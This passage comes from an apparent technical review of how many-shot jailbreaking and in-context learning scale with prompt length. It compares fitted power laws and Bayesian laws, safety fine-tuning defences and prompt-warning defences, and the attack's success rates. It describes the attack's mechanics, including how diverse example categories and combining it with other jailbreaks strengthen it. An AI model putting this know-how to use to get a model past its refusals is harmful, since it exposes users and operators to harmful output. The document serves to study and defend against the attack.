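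It also matters where the measurement errors fall. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), also about training, works out how an error in one point carries through a straight-line fit, and finds that errors at the ends of the measured range do the most damage. For the five prompt lengths above and a forecast at 1,024 shots, the effects are:

| Measurement that is 5% too high | Effect on the forecast NLL at 1,024 shots |
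|---|---|
| 1 shot | 7% too low |
| 4 shots | 1% too high |
| 16 shots | 9% too high |

This is a problem for in-context learning because real curves are often flat at the low end of the range, where a plain power law then doesn't apply but the points have some of the most leverage. Dropping the first few shots from the fit removes the problem but shortens the range, which makes the exponent less certain.

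### What the published tests predicted

Papers on ICL curves use "predict" to mean fitting a curve, testing it on other models or steering strengths, or extrapolating it to more shots. Only the last two results below are extrapolations.

| Work | What the fit left out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, seven real models | Nothing | NRMSE 0.160–0.168 |
| Kowalyshyn and colleagues, random walks on graphs | Nothing | Fit only |
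| Bigelow and colleagues, personas | Some steering strengths | Correlation 0.98 |
| *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, other models | Five models | 13 of 15 errors below 0.07, worst 0.26 |
| Arora and colleagues, small synthetic models | Last 95% of each curve | NRMSE 0.049–0.114 |
| *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, longer prompts | Contexts above 10,000 tokens | Errors 0.017, 0.067 and 0.006 |

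Anthropic's power laws for jailbreaking and its double scaling law also belong with the fits.

Bigelow and colleagues present their formula as a way to predict when many-shot jailbreaking will succeed, but they didn't test whether it can forecast results for longer prompts, because they held out steering strengths and not prompt lengths. Thirteen of the 25 prompt lengths have 16 shots or fewer, so they could fit the formula to those and forecast the other twelve without running the model again. That would directly test the discounted evidence term, since the discount β mostly affects how quickly the value of later shots falls.

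*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* comes closest to a real forecast on full-sized language models. Its formula multiplies a term for training compute by a term for context length, and both terms level off. The context term is

1 − exp(−B (n/n_c)^β)

where n is the prompt length in tokens and β here is an ordinary exponent, unrelated to the evidence discount. A third term makes the score collapse when the prompt is longer than the model can handle. The prompts held as many as 511 worked examples. To test extrapolation, the team refitted the formula without any context above 10,000 tokens and predicted the scores for the longer ones. The average errors were 0.017 on arithmetic, 0.067 on commonsense reasoning and 0.006 on translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the formula had seen all the data, the errors were 0.010, 0.037 and 0.007.

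Those forecasts are good, but they cover an easy stretch of the curve. Ten thousand tokens probably hold dozens of worked examples already, and the paper reports that scores level off quickly, so a flat line from the last fitted point might have done nearly as well. The hard case for a developer is when scores barely change over the first few dozen shots and rise later. The paper's limitations section warns that its assumptions may fail for many-shot jailbreaking.

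Forecasts for other models were less reliable. Most errors on the five models outside the fit were small, but Gemma 2 2B scored 0.26 higher on commonsense reasoning than the formula predicted. The 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models were within 0.10 of their predictions on all three tasks. A formula fitted to one model family can apparently be reasonable for most of another family but badly wrong for one member, with no sign beforehand of which one.

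Performance can also fall as more examples are added. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on long series of examples, and in every model performance rose and then fell. Past 900 examples it dropped sharply, even in the larger models. None of the four laws can produce this shape when fitted to improving performance, since each predicts an NLL that keeps falling or levels off. The context-aware formula can predict a decline in performance only at the model's context limit. Any of them would fit the rising part of such a curve well but fail to forecast the decline that follows.

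## Does safety training lower the curve or flatten it?

Safety training makes a harmful answer less likely, so it raises the answer's NLL. How many shots the protection withstands depends on which parameter of the curve changes. If training raises only the amplitude C, or lowers only the prior in a Bayesian model, the NLL still falls with extra shots, and a long enough prompt brings the behaviour back. If training brings the exponent α close to zero, extra shots barely help the attacker. Raising the floor K also works, because it caps the probability of the answer.

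The invented curve with C = 4, α = 0.5 and no floor reaches a probability of 50% at 33 shots. Doubling C moves that point to 133 shots, which is still a short prompt for a recent model. Cutting α to 0.1 instead moves it to about 41 million shots. Adding a floor of 1 nat keeps the probability below 37% at any number of shots.

Anthropic cites theoretical work by Wolf and colleagues, who assume that a model does Bayesian inference over its prompt. They show that for any behaviour such a model is capable of, some long enough prompt can bring it out. If they are right, safety training only makes the required prompt longer, unless it removes the capability.

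### Ordinary safety training

Anthropic tracked the curves through the two usual stages of turning a raw language model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, and a second model scores them. The team measured the NLL of insults at several points in both stages, and the NLL of deceptive answers at several points in RL.

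In all three tests C rose and α did not fall. On insults, RL seems to have had a larger effect than supervised training, since the plot of the RL snapshots runs from about 100 to 160 nats and the plot of the supervised snapshots only from about 100 to 120. Anthropic also saw no significant change in K.

Overconfidence can't be the main reason RL raised Claude 2.0's insult curve. RL can make a model more confident in general, which raises the NLL of every unusual answer, even if the model has learned nothing about insults. To check, Anthropic recomputed the curve at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. The temperature divides the scores of the candidate tokens before the model turns them into probabilities, so a higher one makes the model less confident. The best setting, 1.3, lowered the curve by much less than RL had raised it.

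Raising C can still greatly increase the number of shots an attack needs when the exponent is small. Claude 2.0's exponent on policy-breaking requests is roughly 0.08, which is probably too low because the estimate ignores the floor. At that exponent, raising C by 20% multiplies the shots needed by about ten, from 256 to about 2,500. That many would still fit in a million-token prompt, which would hold about 2,900 shots of the length Anthropic used. Anthropic adds that combining the attack with other jailbreaks can lower the intercept again, and doubts that a defence will last if it leaves the exponent unchanged.

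### Training on the attack itself

Anthropic then trained models on many-shot prompts directly. For the supervised version, it built prompts with 1 to 10 examples. The example questions, example answers and final question could each be harmless or harmful, but the final answer was always harmless. Anthropic trained the model on about a billion tokens and tested it on prompts of up to 30 shots. Harmful answers became less likely at zero shots, but α hardly changed.

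The RL experiment started from a version of Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic model, that had not yet been through RL. Many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots replaced the usual prompts for teaching harmlessness. Training raised C but left α unchanged. Increasing the share of many-shot prompts to as much as half of the training mix did not change the result qualitatively.

With prompts full of harmless answers, by contrast, extra examples no longer made a harmless answer more likely after enough supervised training, so the slope of that curve went to zero. The model was probably already as likely to give such answers without examples as it would ever be. A zero slope can therefore mean that a curve has reached its floor, so it doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to learn from examples.

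The finding that only C moves is less secure than it looks, because the harmful answers were long and the curves covered a narrow range. Suppose a curve falls from 280 to 250 nats, and training adds 30 nats at every prompt length. This raises only the floor, K, but on logarithmic axes the line moves up and its slope shrinks by only about 10%. Prompts of 1 to 30 shots therefore provide little evidence to distinguish a higher C from a higher K. Still, Anthropic's shorter summary reports that harmful answers came back after more shots, so any rise in the floor was too small to stop them.

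Anthropic also tried two defences that change the prompt instead of the model. With 205 shots and no defence, 61% of the attacks on deceptive requests succeeded. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt cut this to 54%, and adding written warnings before and after the prompt cut it to 2%. Shorter prompts gave similar results. These are success rates, not fitted curves, so they don't show whether the warnings delay the behaviour or prevent it.

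### The prior and what the model knows

Unlike C and α, the Bayesian law can distinguish two ways that training might change a model. Training might change the prior ρ, which is the probability the model assigns to a task, or it might change what the model has learned about the task, which is measured by P, the probability that the task gives to its own examples. Arora and colleagues tested this on their small GINC models, which had been trained on equal amounts of text from five HMMs. They trained the models further to favour one of these, HMM 0.

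In supervised fine-tuning, the models were trained on more text from HMM 0. A small amount of this text changed the prior a lot and P very little. Past a certain amount, which was higher for larger models, nearly all the prior moved to HMM 0. P for the other four HMMs also eventually fell, at about the same amount of text for every model size.

The other method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of texts and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The preferred text came from HMM 0 and the rejected text from one of the other four HMMs. DPO lowered P for all five, including HMM 0, which it was meant to favour. Arora and colleagues say this is a known failure of DPO, probably because it rewards only the gap between the two probabilities. All four of their formulas also fitted worse as DPO went on, so the fitted values of P are less reliable.

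Lowering P⁺ reduces the evidence from each shot and limits how probable the answer can become, while lowering the prior does neither. In the invented trait example with a prior of 0.001, the turning point comes at about 16 shots. If training cuts P⁺ from 0.9 to 0.3, each shot provides half as much evidence, and the turning point moves to about 31 shots. The probability of the answer also never passes 30%, however long the prompt. A lower P⁺ is therefore the Bayesian counterpart of a higher floor.

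Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-tuned one. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted priors on the HarmBench requests and on all three sets of persona questions, but the posterior on the unsafe task eventually approached 100% in both versions. They conclude that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior", perhaps because it uses so little computation compared with pretraining.

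Part of that result follows from the formula, because whenever the prior is above zero and P⁺ is larger than P⁻, the posterior approaches 100% with enough shots. The experiment can show that this happens within prompts that fit in the model's context window. The evidence for that is good on the persona questions, where the law fitted closely, but weak on HarmBench, where it fitted much worse. The instruction-tuned model was also better at learning from examples on most of the other tasks, so its training apparently changed more than the priors on unsafe behaviour.

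### What a tenfold cut buys

The length of the delay depends heavily on the formula. The table starts from the invented examples in earlier sections and gives the number of shots at which the answer's probability reaches 50%. For the Bayesian laws, each cut makes the prior ten times smaller. The power law has no prior, so each cut instead makes the one-shot probability ten times smaller, which adds 2.3 nats to C.

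| Size of the cut | Bayesian law | Bayesian law with discounted evidence | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 21 | 33 |
| 10 times | 21 | 38 | 83 |
| 100 times | 26 | 59 | 154 |
| 1,000 times | 31 | 85 | 248 |

As with the discounted Bayesian law, each cut under the power law raises the number of shots needed by more than the one before. Doubling C is also a large change, since it lowers the one-shot probability 55-fold, from 2% to 0.03%.

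Lowering the curve doesn't help much against very long prompts. To resist prompts of up to 2,900 shots, a developer would need to cut the one-shot probability tenfold about 15 times under the power law, 32 times under the discounted law and 550 times under the undiscounted one. Fifteen cuts would already put that probability below one in 10^16.

### Training on longer prompts

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, on prompts with 8 to 49 examples of harmful answers or 8 to 65 insults. Each prompt ended with a refusal or a polite answer. The training set also included ordinary conversations and number puzzles, and had about 4,000 examples in all.

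They tested with 0 to 48 shots on new questions from the two training sets, Harmful1 and Insults, and on two other sets of harmful requests, Harmful2 and Harmful3. They took the logarithm of the average NLL per token at each prompt length and fitted a straight line to the results. They also tested a defence called input sanitization, in which the company running the model removes speaker labels from the user's text, so attackers have to make up their own.

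The table gives the slope and then the intercept of each line. A negative slope means that examples make the harmful answer more likely.

| Data set | Before fine-tuning, labels stripped | After fine-tuning, labels stripped | After fine-tuning, normal labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | −0.022, 0.05 | −0.013, 0.10 | −0.011, 0.10 |
| Harmful2 | −0.003, 0.18 | 0.003, 0.21 | 0.010, 0.16 |
| Harmful3 | −0.007, 0.19 | 0.001, 0.18 | 0.002, 0.16 |
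| Insults | −0.013, 0.37 | 0.005, 0.37 | 0.001, 0.35 |

With labels stripped, fine-tuning cut the slope on Harmful1 by about 40% and made the other three slopes zero or slightly positive. The intercepts moved by 0.05 at most. This is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's result, in which the intercept moved and the slope did not. With normal labels, the slope on insults went from −0.013 to 0.001.

Fine-tuning also changed the model's behaviour. Two language models judged whether its responses to the longest prompts (28 shots for Harmful3, 48 for the others) were appropriate. Before fine-tuning, with normal labels, about 55% of responses were appropriate on Harmful1, 71% on Harmful2, 79% on Harmful3 and 4% on Insults. After fine-tuning, between 96% and 99% were appropriate on all four. The fine-tuned model could still learn a new task from examples in the prompt, and it refused fewer harmless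 requests than the original, but the judges preferred the original model's replies in long, friendly conversations.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering as a defence, using vectors meant to help the model distinguish its own words from the user's. The vectors either had no effect on the attack or disrupted the model's normal use of its prompt. Training the model to use the vectors did no better than fine-tuning alone.

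### The projection to 256 shots

The slope on Harmful1 stayed negative after fine-tuning, so Ackerman and Panickssery estimated when the protection would run out. They estimated that jailbreaks on this data set begin at an NLL of about 1.0 per token, where the log NLL is 0. After fine-tuning, the log NLL was 0.03 at 48 shots. The slopes in their table seem to be per doubling of the number of shots, because this roughly reproduces the values at 48 shots. With a decline of 0.011 per doubling, the curve would reach 0 after 2.7 more doublings, at about 320 shots. Their own estimate is about 2^8, or 256 shots, and about 32,000 tokens.

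This estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Varying the slope within its stated margin of error moves it between about 240 and 480 shots, and changing the threshold moves it far more. With labels stripped, the original model had a logarithm of −0.06 at 48 shots, already past the supposed threshold, but it still responded appropriately 99% of the time. If jailbreaks began at −0.06, the same line would predict failure at about 14,000 shots.

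The other observation behind the threshold is also weak evidence for it. With normal labels, the original model responded appropriately about 94% of the time at four shots, which they interpreted as the start of jailbreaking. But it scored about the same with no examples.

The paper gives the model's context window as 8,192 tokens and says the prompt would have to be four times longer than that. But Meta released Llama 3.1 with a window of about 128,000 tokens, so anyone could run the fine-tuned model at 256 or 500 shots and check the forecast.

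### Why the results differ

The obvious difference is the length of the training prompts. Anthropic trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested only at lengths that their training had roughly covered. Their flat slopes are therefore little evidence about longer prompts. They acknowledge that the curves could start to fall beyond 48 shots, but think it unlikely because Anthropic saw no change of slope up to hundreds of shots. That is weak support, because Anthropic's long curves came from models without this training.

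Length can't be the whole explanation, though. If training flattened the curve at the lengths it covered, Anthropic's curves should have been flat from 1 to 10 shots, which is about two thirds of a logarithmic axis running from 1 to 30. They may not have been because short prompts gave the model little to unlearn. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to only about 1% of policy-breaking requests at 8 shots, so the harmless answer may already have been close to its maximum probability. Llama gave unsuitable answers to nearly half of the Harmful1 requests at 48 shots, so training had much more to correct. This is a guess, and nobody has varied the length of the training prompts while keeping everything else the same.

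The amount of training suggests the opposite. Anthropic used about a billion tokens, while the 4,000 examples for Llama, each at most 8,192 tokens long, total at most 33 million.

The models also differ in size and initial slope. Anthropic found that larger models tend to have larger exponents, and Llama, with 8 billion parameters, is fairly small. Its curves were shallow to begin with. The steepest slope in the table, −0.022 per doubling, corresponds to an exponent of about 0.07 if the logarithm is base 10 and about 0.03 if it is natural. A slope that small is easier to bring to zero than a steep one, but it can still be harmful. On insults, a slope of −0.013 was enough to take the original model from 98% appropriate responses with no examples to 4% at 48 shots. The fine-tuned model's slope on Harmful1 is nearly as steep.

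Anthropic summed the NLL over the tokens in an answer, while Ackerman and Panickssery averaged it per token. If every answer has the same length, averaging divides the whole curve by a constant and doesn't change the exponent. When lengths vary, summing gives long answers more weight, so the two methods could disagree if training affected long and short answers differently. This difference in method seems unlikely to turn a falling curve into a flat one.

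The choice of formula may matter more. Anthropic fitted the floor, K, separately from the exponent. A straight line has no floor, so a rise in K shows up as a flatter slope even if the exponent stays the same. Llama's flat lines could therefore mean that the model stopped learning from the harmful examples, or that the harmful answers hit a higher floor. Anthropic lists both as things an effective defence should do, but they imply different forecasts. A curve approaching a floor above the threshold never reaches the threshold, while a shallow straight line eventually does.

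### Newer models

Recent evidence on the shape of the curve is thin. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released in 2024, showed the same kind of falling curve that Anthropic had found in models from 2023. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, a preprint from May 2026, still treats many-shot jailbreaking as an unsolved problem in safety-aligned models and reports that the attack grows stronger with more examples. As harmful examples accumulate, the model's internal representation of a fixed harmful question drifts step by step away from the region that safety training associates with refusal. The paper interprets this drift as a kind of fine-tuning by prompt, in which N harmful examples act like training updates on those examples.

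That is evidence that the behaviour persists, but it doesn't show whether training changed C, α or K in any particular model. A refusal rate at one prompt length can't show this for the latest commercial models either. A developer would have to publish results at several lengths, extending well beyond the longest prompts used in training.

The preprint's proposed defence is to add one fixed safety demonstration when the model is running. If one demonstration works against hundreds of harmful ones, that is a problem for formulas that weight every demonstration equally, because under those formulas one refusal should cancel only about one harmful answer.

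## Where the fitted curves stop describing behaviour

A formula can closely fit an NLL curve and still mislead a developer about what the model will do. The NLL may track something other than the behaviour, or the average may hide large differences between questions. The number of shots also doesn't capture what the examples contain, and real curves sometimes reverse direction.

### A smooth NLL and a fast rise in behaviour

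In Anthropic's tests of Claude 2.0 on deceptive requests, the share of harmful responses rose from 0.4% at one shot to 37% at 64. Over the same range, the NLL of the specified answers to policy-breaking requests fell smoothly along a power law. To compare the two measures, we can take the negative logarithm of the harmful response rate, which falls from 2.84 at 16 shots to 0.32 at 205. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.86, while the exponent for the specified answers was about 0.08 at most, if we ignore the floor.

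One likely reason is that the NLL of a long answer combines the NLL of complying at all with the NLL of one exact wording. A formula fitted to the total mostly describes the wording. Suppose the opening words, which decide whether the model complies, contribute 6 nats and the rest of the answer contributes 494. If examples reduce the opening to 1 nat, the total falls by only 1%, from 500 to 495, but the compliance rate rises from 0.25% to 37%. If they instead reduce the rest by 50 nats and leave the opening unchanged, the total falls by 10% but the compliance rate stays at 0.25%.

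Yes/no answers avoid this problem, and a power law constrains their behaviour fairly tightly. With no floor, the probability of the answer after n shots is exp(−C n^(−α)). For it to rise from 10% to 90%, the NLL must fall 22-fold, from 2.3 nats to 0.105. That takes 22 times as many shots if α is 1 and about 480 times as many if α is 0.5. Making the same rise with only four times as many shots would require an α of about 2.2. A faster rise than the fitted exponent allows is evidence against the power law, even if the NLL curve looks straight on logarithmic axes.

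How the model picks tokens can make the rise in the response rate more abrupt. If it samples each token in proportion to its probability, the response rate follows the probability. If it always picks the more likely of two possible answers, the rate for an answer jumps from 0% to 100% as its probability passes 50%.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, describes a similar effect in learning curves generally. Scoring each attempt as right or wrong against an arbitrary threshold turns an exponential curve into an S-shaped one, so the S-shape comes from the scale, not the learner. Novikov recommends choosing a better scale. That is good advice for studying the learning process, but a developer who wants to know whether a model will answer a harmful request still needs a yes-or-no answer.

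Response rates have problems too. The percentages in Anthropic's table are all multiples of 1/256, so the 0.4% at one shot was apparently a single response. The classifier that judged the responses agreed with human labels about 98% of the time on 2,000 test cases, which is good, but its errors could still distort the measurement when the true rate is 1%. The measured rate also depends on the judging method. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that, on four commercial models, searching responses for typical refusal phrases gave higher attack success rates than asking a language model to judge.

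Log-probabilities can reveal changes that sampling misses, but detecting a change early is not the same as predicting the response rate. Arora and colleagues partly address this by recording only the probability of the relevant part of each response. When long answers are necessary, researchers could also measure the response rate at a few prompt lengths to check whether a given fall in NLL corresponds to any change in behaviour.

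### An average of many different curves

Researchers usually average an ICL curve over many questions, and the average can have a shape that no single question's curve has. For example, averaging exponential curves can produce the bounded power law exactly.

Suppose that examples help with every question, but at different speeds. For a question with rate λ, the NLL above the floor after n shots is C e^(−λn). Suppose also that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, with shape parameter a, second parameter b and mean a/b.

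1. The density of the rates is b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a), where Γ is the gamma function, a constant here that makes the density add up to 1.
2. To average e^(−λn), multiply it by this density and integrate over λ. The two exponentials combine into e^(−(b+n)λ).
3. The integral of λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+n)λ) over all positive λ is Γ(a)/(b+n)^a.
4. The gamma functions cancel and leave b^a/(b+n)^a, which equals (1 + n/b)^(−a).

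Multiplying by C and adding the floor K gives the bounded power law, C(1 + n/b)^(−a) + K, with α = a and n_c = b. The earlier invented curve, with C = 4, α = 0.5, K = 0 and n_c = 15, could therefore be an average of exponentials whose mean rate is 1/30 per shot.

| Shots (n) | Average NLL over all questions | NLL of a question with the mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 2.43 |
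| 60 | 1.79 | 0.54 |
| 240 | 0.97 | 0.001 |
| 960 | 0.50 | about 0 |

The average falls much more slowly because the slow questions make up most of it once the model has learned the fast ones. At 240 shots, the 28% of questions with rates below 1/240 account for about 85% of the average NLL.

The fast questions matter more for safety, because an attacker can choose which question to ask. At 30 shots, the average NLL in this example is 2.3 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. But on the questions with rates above 0.1, about 8% of the total, the model already gives the specified answer more than 80% of the time.

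Sudden switches can produce the same average. If each question stays at 4 nats and then drops to zero at its own number of shots, the average NLL is 4 times the share of questions that haven't switched yet. If 24% of questions haven't switched by 240 shots, the average is again 0.97 nats. The model would then give the specified answer about 76% of the time, compared with 38% if every question had an NLL of 0.97 nats. A bounded power law fits both cases perfectly, so the fit doesn't show which one occurred.

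### The same effect in repeated attempts

When a model makes k independent attempts at a problem and succeeds if any attempt is right, the curve for each problem can be derived directly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially in k. Yet researchers had found that minus the logarithm of the average success rate within k attempts, taken over many problems, follows a power law in k.

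Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this with two existing datasets. In one, the Pythia family of language models attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, models including Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B responded to repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench prompts. The curve for each problem or prompt was exponential, as expected, while most of the averages followed a power law.

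They proved that, under mild conditions, the average chance that all k attempts fail follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of single-attempt success rates p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. This means there have to be enough nearly impossible problems. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average is 1/(k+1), which is still 1% after 99 attempts. For a single problem with a 50% success rate, the chance that every attempt fails drops to about 0.1% after ten.

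The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B was an exception because its average fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it complied with every prompt at least once within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no nearly impossible prompts to slow the average's fall.

The spread of success rates is also useful for forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculated the average curve from it. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold compared with the usual straight-line fit to the average curve, or equivalently needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. A similar method for ICL would fit a curve to each question, estimate the spread of rates and average the resulting forecasts.

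Halder and colleagues work out what happens when no prompt is nearly impossible. They consider the chance that a model responds safely to a prompt, and call the highest value this chance can approach p̂. After many attempts, the average chance that every response is safe is proportional to

k^(−ν) e^(−μk), with μ = −ln p̂

where ν depends on how many prompts are close to the maximum. If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, p̂ is 1, μ is zero and the chance falls as a power law. If even the safest prompt sometimes fails, the exponential takes over. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, p̂ was 1 without an attack and about 0.9 under an attack that adds optimised text to the prompt. After 50 attempts, the exponential factor alone is 0.9^50, or 0.5%.

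The same change could happen in an ICL curve. If every question in the invented example learned faster by 0.01 per shot, the average NLL after n shots would be multiplied by e^(−0.01n). The new average would differ from the original by less than 10% over the first ten shots, but at 240 shots it would be 0.09 nats instead of 0.97. A developer who fitted the bounded power law to the early points would expect the model's resistance to fade slowly, but it would collapse.

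If attempts are independent, the failure rate on each problem must fall exponentially with the number of attempts, but nothing guarantees an exponential curve for each question as shots accumulate. The Bayesian scaling law predicts an exponential approach to the limit only well past the turning point, and there is reason to doubt that models follow that law exactly. So the results on repeated attempts show that averaging can create a power law, but not whether it did so in the jailbreaking curves.

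### Training, practice and single prompts

The training of language models shows averaging at a much larger scale. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of text during more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training text.

The loss on a single token typically stayed high, dropped within a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The drop came at about the same time in runs with different random starting points, so it wasn't just noise. The number of tokens whose loss dropped at each stage of training declined as a power law. Wang and colleagues closely reproduced how fast the average loss fell by giving every token the same typical drop and varying only its timing.

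These individual curves are steps rather than exponentials, like the version of the invented example in which each question switches suddenly. Wang and colleagues also used the timing to choose which training text to emphasise, and the loss fell 11% faster, which makes their account more convincing than a good fit alone would. However, their account is about training rather than ICL.

Researchers who study human practice have argued for decades about whether exponential or power-law curves describe improvement better. Novikov argues that the question has no general answer, because the shape depends mainly on the situations the learner meets. In Novikov's model, each situation k comes up with probability p_k, and the learner masters it the first time. After t rounds, the chance that the next situation is one the learner has already mastered is

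L(t) = 1 − Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^t

The curve is exponential, with a rate of about 1/K, if K situations are equally common, and follows a power law if a few situations are common and a long tail is rare. Novikov also shows that three different mechanisms can produce curves of indistinguishable shape, and concludes that a learner's internal structure can't be inferred from the shape of its learning curve.

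If this carried over to ICL, the exponent α would reflect both the model and the spread of difficulty in the test questions. Anthropic found similar exponents across four categories of requests, which could mean that the categories had a similar mix of easy and hard questions. But larger models often had larger exponents on the same questions, so the model must matter too. Novikov's model also leaves out transfer between situations and generalisation, while ICL consists largely of generalising from the examples to a new question.

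The published plots show averages. Plotting the NLL separately for each question would be the most direct test of the averaging explanation, because it would show whether the individual curves are power laws, exponentials or sudden switches. Anthropic's method for measuring response rates would make these curves fairly easy to obtain. It removes examples from the start of the prompt, so the same final question appears after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 205 shots.

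The closest evidence comes from a task in which a model reads a random walk on a hidden graph and has to continue it, like the grid and ring experiment described earlier. *ICLR* (2025), a paper on how a model's internal representations change with the prompt, reports that accuracy on a hexagonal graph rises in two phases as the walk gets longer. A single power law has no second phase, and a two-task Bayesian law has only one turning point. But the task isn't a list of questions and answers, so this result doesn't show that jailbreaking curves have hidden steps.

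### Examples that don't match the question

Every formula so far takes only the number of shots as input. Anthropic usually drew the examples and the final question from the same set, so this number was enough to describe the prompt. Anthropic also tested prompts where the two came from different sets.

In one test, the final question was about deception. The attack failed when every example came from the discrimination category, but examples from all the categories except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. In most categories, leaving the question's own category out of the examples weakened the attack, but the rate of harmful responses still rose with the number of shots. Diverse examples also mattered in the HarmBench replication.

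Two prompts with the same number of shots can have quite different effects, and no single choice of the power-law constants C, α and K can reproduce both. A Bayesian model may explain this. Suppose the model assigns a prior of 0.001 to a persona that answers only discriminatory requests and 0.0001 to one that answers any request. Examples of discrimination fit both personas equally well, so the first stays ten times as probable as the second however many examples the prompt contains. On a question about deception, the probability of a harmful answer therefore levels off at 1/11, or about 9%. Examples from several categories rule out the first persona, so the probability approaches 100%.

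Arora and colleagues allow examples to differ in how informative they are, through the ICL efficiency κ. But κ only stretches or compresses the curve along the axis of shots. It can delay the turning point but can't lower the level the curve reaches, which is what changes in this example. Someone who fitted a low κ to the flat curve would forecast that a long enough prompt of narrow examples will eventually succeed, while the two-persona model predicts that it won't.

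The untied version of the Bayesian law can describe this situation, but it had the worst forecasts on GINC. The extra parameters it needs to represent mismatched examples therefore make it much harder to fit from a few shots. Directly measuring how the model responds when the examples come from one category and the question from another might help determine those parameters.

Another reply is to fit a separate curve for each kind of prompt. This can describe the data, but the number of curves grows quickly. Four categories can be combined into 15 sets of examples, and each set can come before a question from any of the four categories, which makes 60 curves. With three parameters per power law, that is 180 parameters, even before the proportions of examples are varied. Each curve can be extrapolated to more shots, but it can't predict performance on an untested mixture.

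Combining many-shot prompts with other attacks causes similar problems. When Anthropic added a second attack to the many-shot prompt, the second attack had a large effect with no examples and a much smaller one with many. A formula that treats this attack as a fixed shift in the log odds, as the steering formula treats a steering vector, would therefore overestimate its effect on long prompts. The effect of a version tuned on ten-shot prompts didn't depend as strongly on length.

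### Curves that turn back and the end of the context window

More examples can also make a model worse at the task they demonstrate, as in the earlier comparison where every model improved and then declined. How often this happens seems to depend on the task. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) tested eleven open-weight models on prompts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. All eleven improved consistently at classification as the number of examples grew. Most also improved at summarisation, though more gradually. Gains on the other types of task varied.

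A mismatch between the prompt and the training data is one possible cause of a decline. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) tests whether models can combine pieces of knowledge that appeared separately during training. Performance was best with one worked example and fell with more. The paper's explanation is that each added example makes the prompt less like the training text by adding more elements that the training text lacked. When the training and test data differed only a little, performance rose with more examples and didn't fall afterwards. If this explanation is right, a curve could turn down because of what the examples contain, and a formula fitted to well-matched examples would not predict the decline.

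Constraints on the fitted parameters can also rule out a decline in performance in advance. In Arora and colleagues' code, the power law's C must be positive and α can't be negative, so the fitted NLL can only fall or stay flat as n grows. For the version of the Bayesian law they mainly used, they required each task to give its own examples a higher probability than other tasks do. They say this made the fits slightly worse but easier to interpret. It also means the fitted probability of the demonstrated answer can only rise with more shots. If the measured curve falls, the closest fit these formulas allow is a nearly flat line through the middle. A plot would show the error, but averaging over several data sets might hide it.

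Relaxing the constraints would help fit a curve that only falls. A curve that rises and then falls needs another term, like the context-limit term in the context-aware formula. Fitting the extra term requires data from the decline, which a developer who has measured only short prompts doesn't have.

Arora and colleagues dropped the last 10% of the context window to avoid the decline near its end. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare formulas for learning from examples, since the decline may have a different cause. It also removes little of the curve on a logarithmic axis, because going from 90% to 100% of the window increases n by only 11%, or about 0.15 doublings.

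In a million-token context window, the last 10% is 100,000 tokens, or about 290 shots of the length that Anthropic used. The fitted curves don't describe the model's behaviour there, although the longest prompts are the ones a developer most needs to forecast. The decline could make a jailbreak less effective, if the model loses track of the pattern in the examples, or it could also weaken the model's refusals. If the decline starts at 70% of the window in one model and 95% in another, a fixed 90% cut-off includes some of the decline in the first model's fit and excludes good data from the second's.

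## Deriving the curves from attention heads

Anthropic fitted its power laws to model behaviour, but it also tried to explain them by deriving a power law from a single attention head, in an appendix to its April 2024 preprint on many-shot jailbreaking. If the derivation holds for real models, a developer could measure one parameter of the curve in the network instead of fitting it to behaviour.

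### One head and a start token

In this toy model, everything the network learns from the n examples reaches the final question through one attention head. The head divides its attention among the examples and a start token at the beginning of the prompt.

1. The head gives every shot the same score, a₁, and gives the start token a score of a₀. To turn scores into shares of attention, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, an operation called softmax.
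2. Let c = e^(a₀ − a₁), the weight of the start token relative to one shot. The start token's share is then c/(n + c), and each shot's share is 1/(n + c).
3. The head copies a vector from each token and adds the vectors up in proportion to these shares. Leaving out a fixed matrix that multiplies every vector, the output is c/(n + c) times the start token's vector plus n/(n + c) times the average of the shots' vectors.
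4. As n grows, the start token's share goes to zero, and the output approaches v, the average vector over all possible shots.

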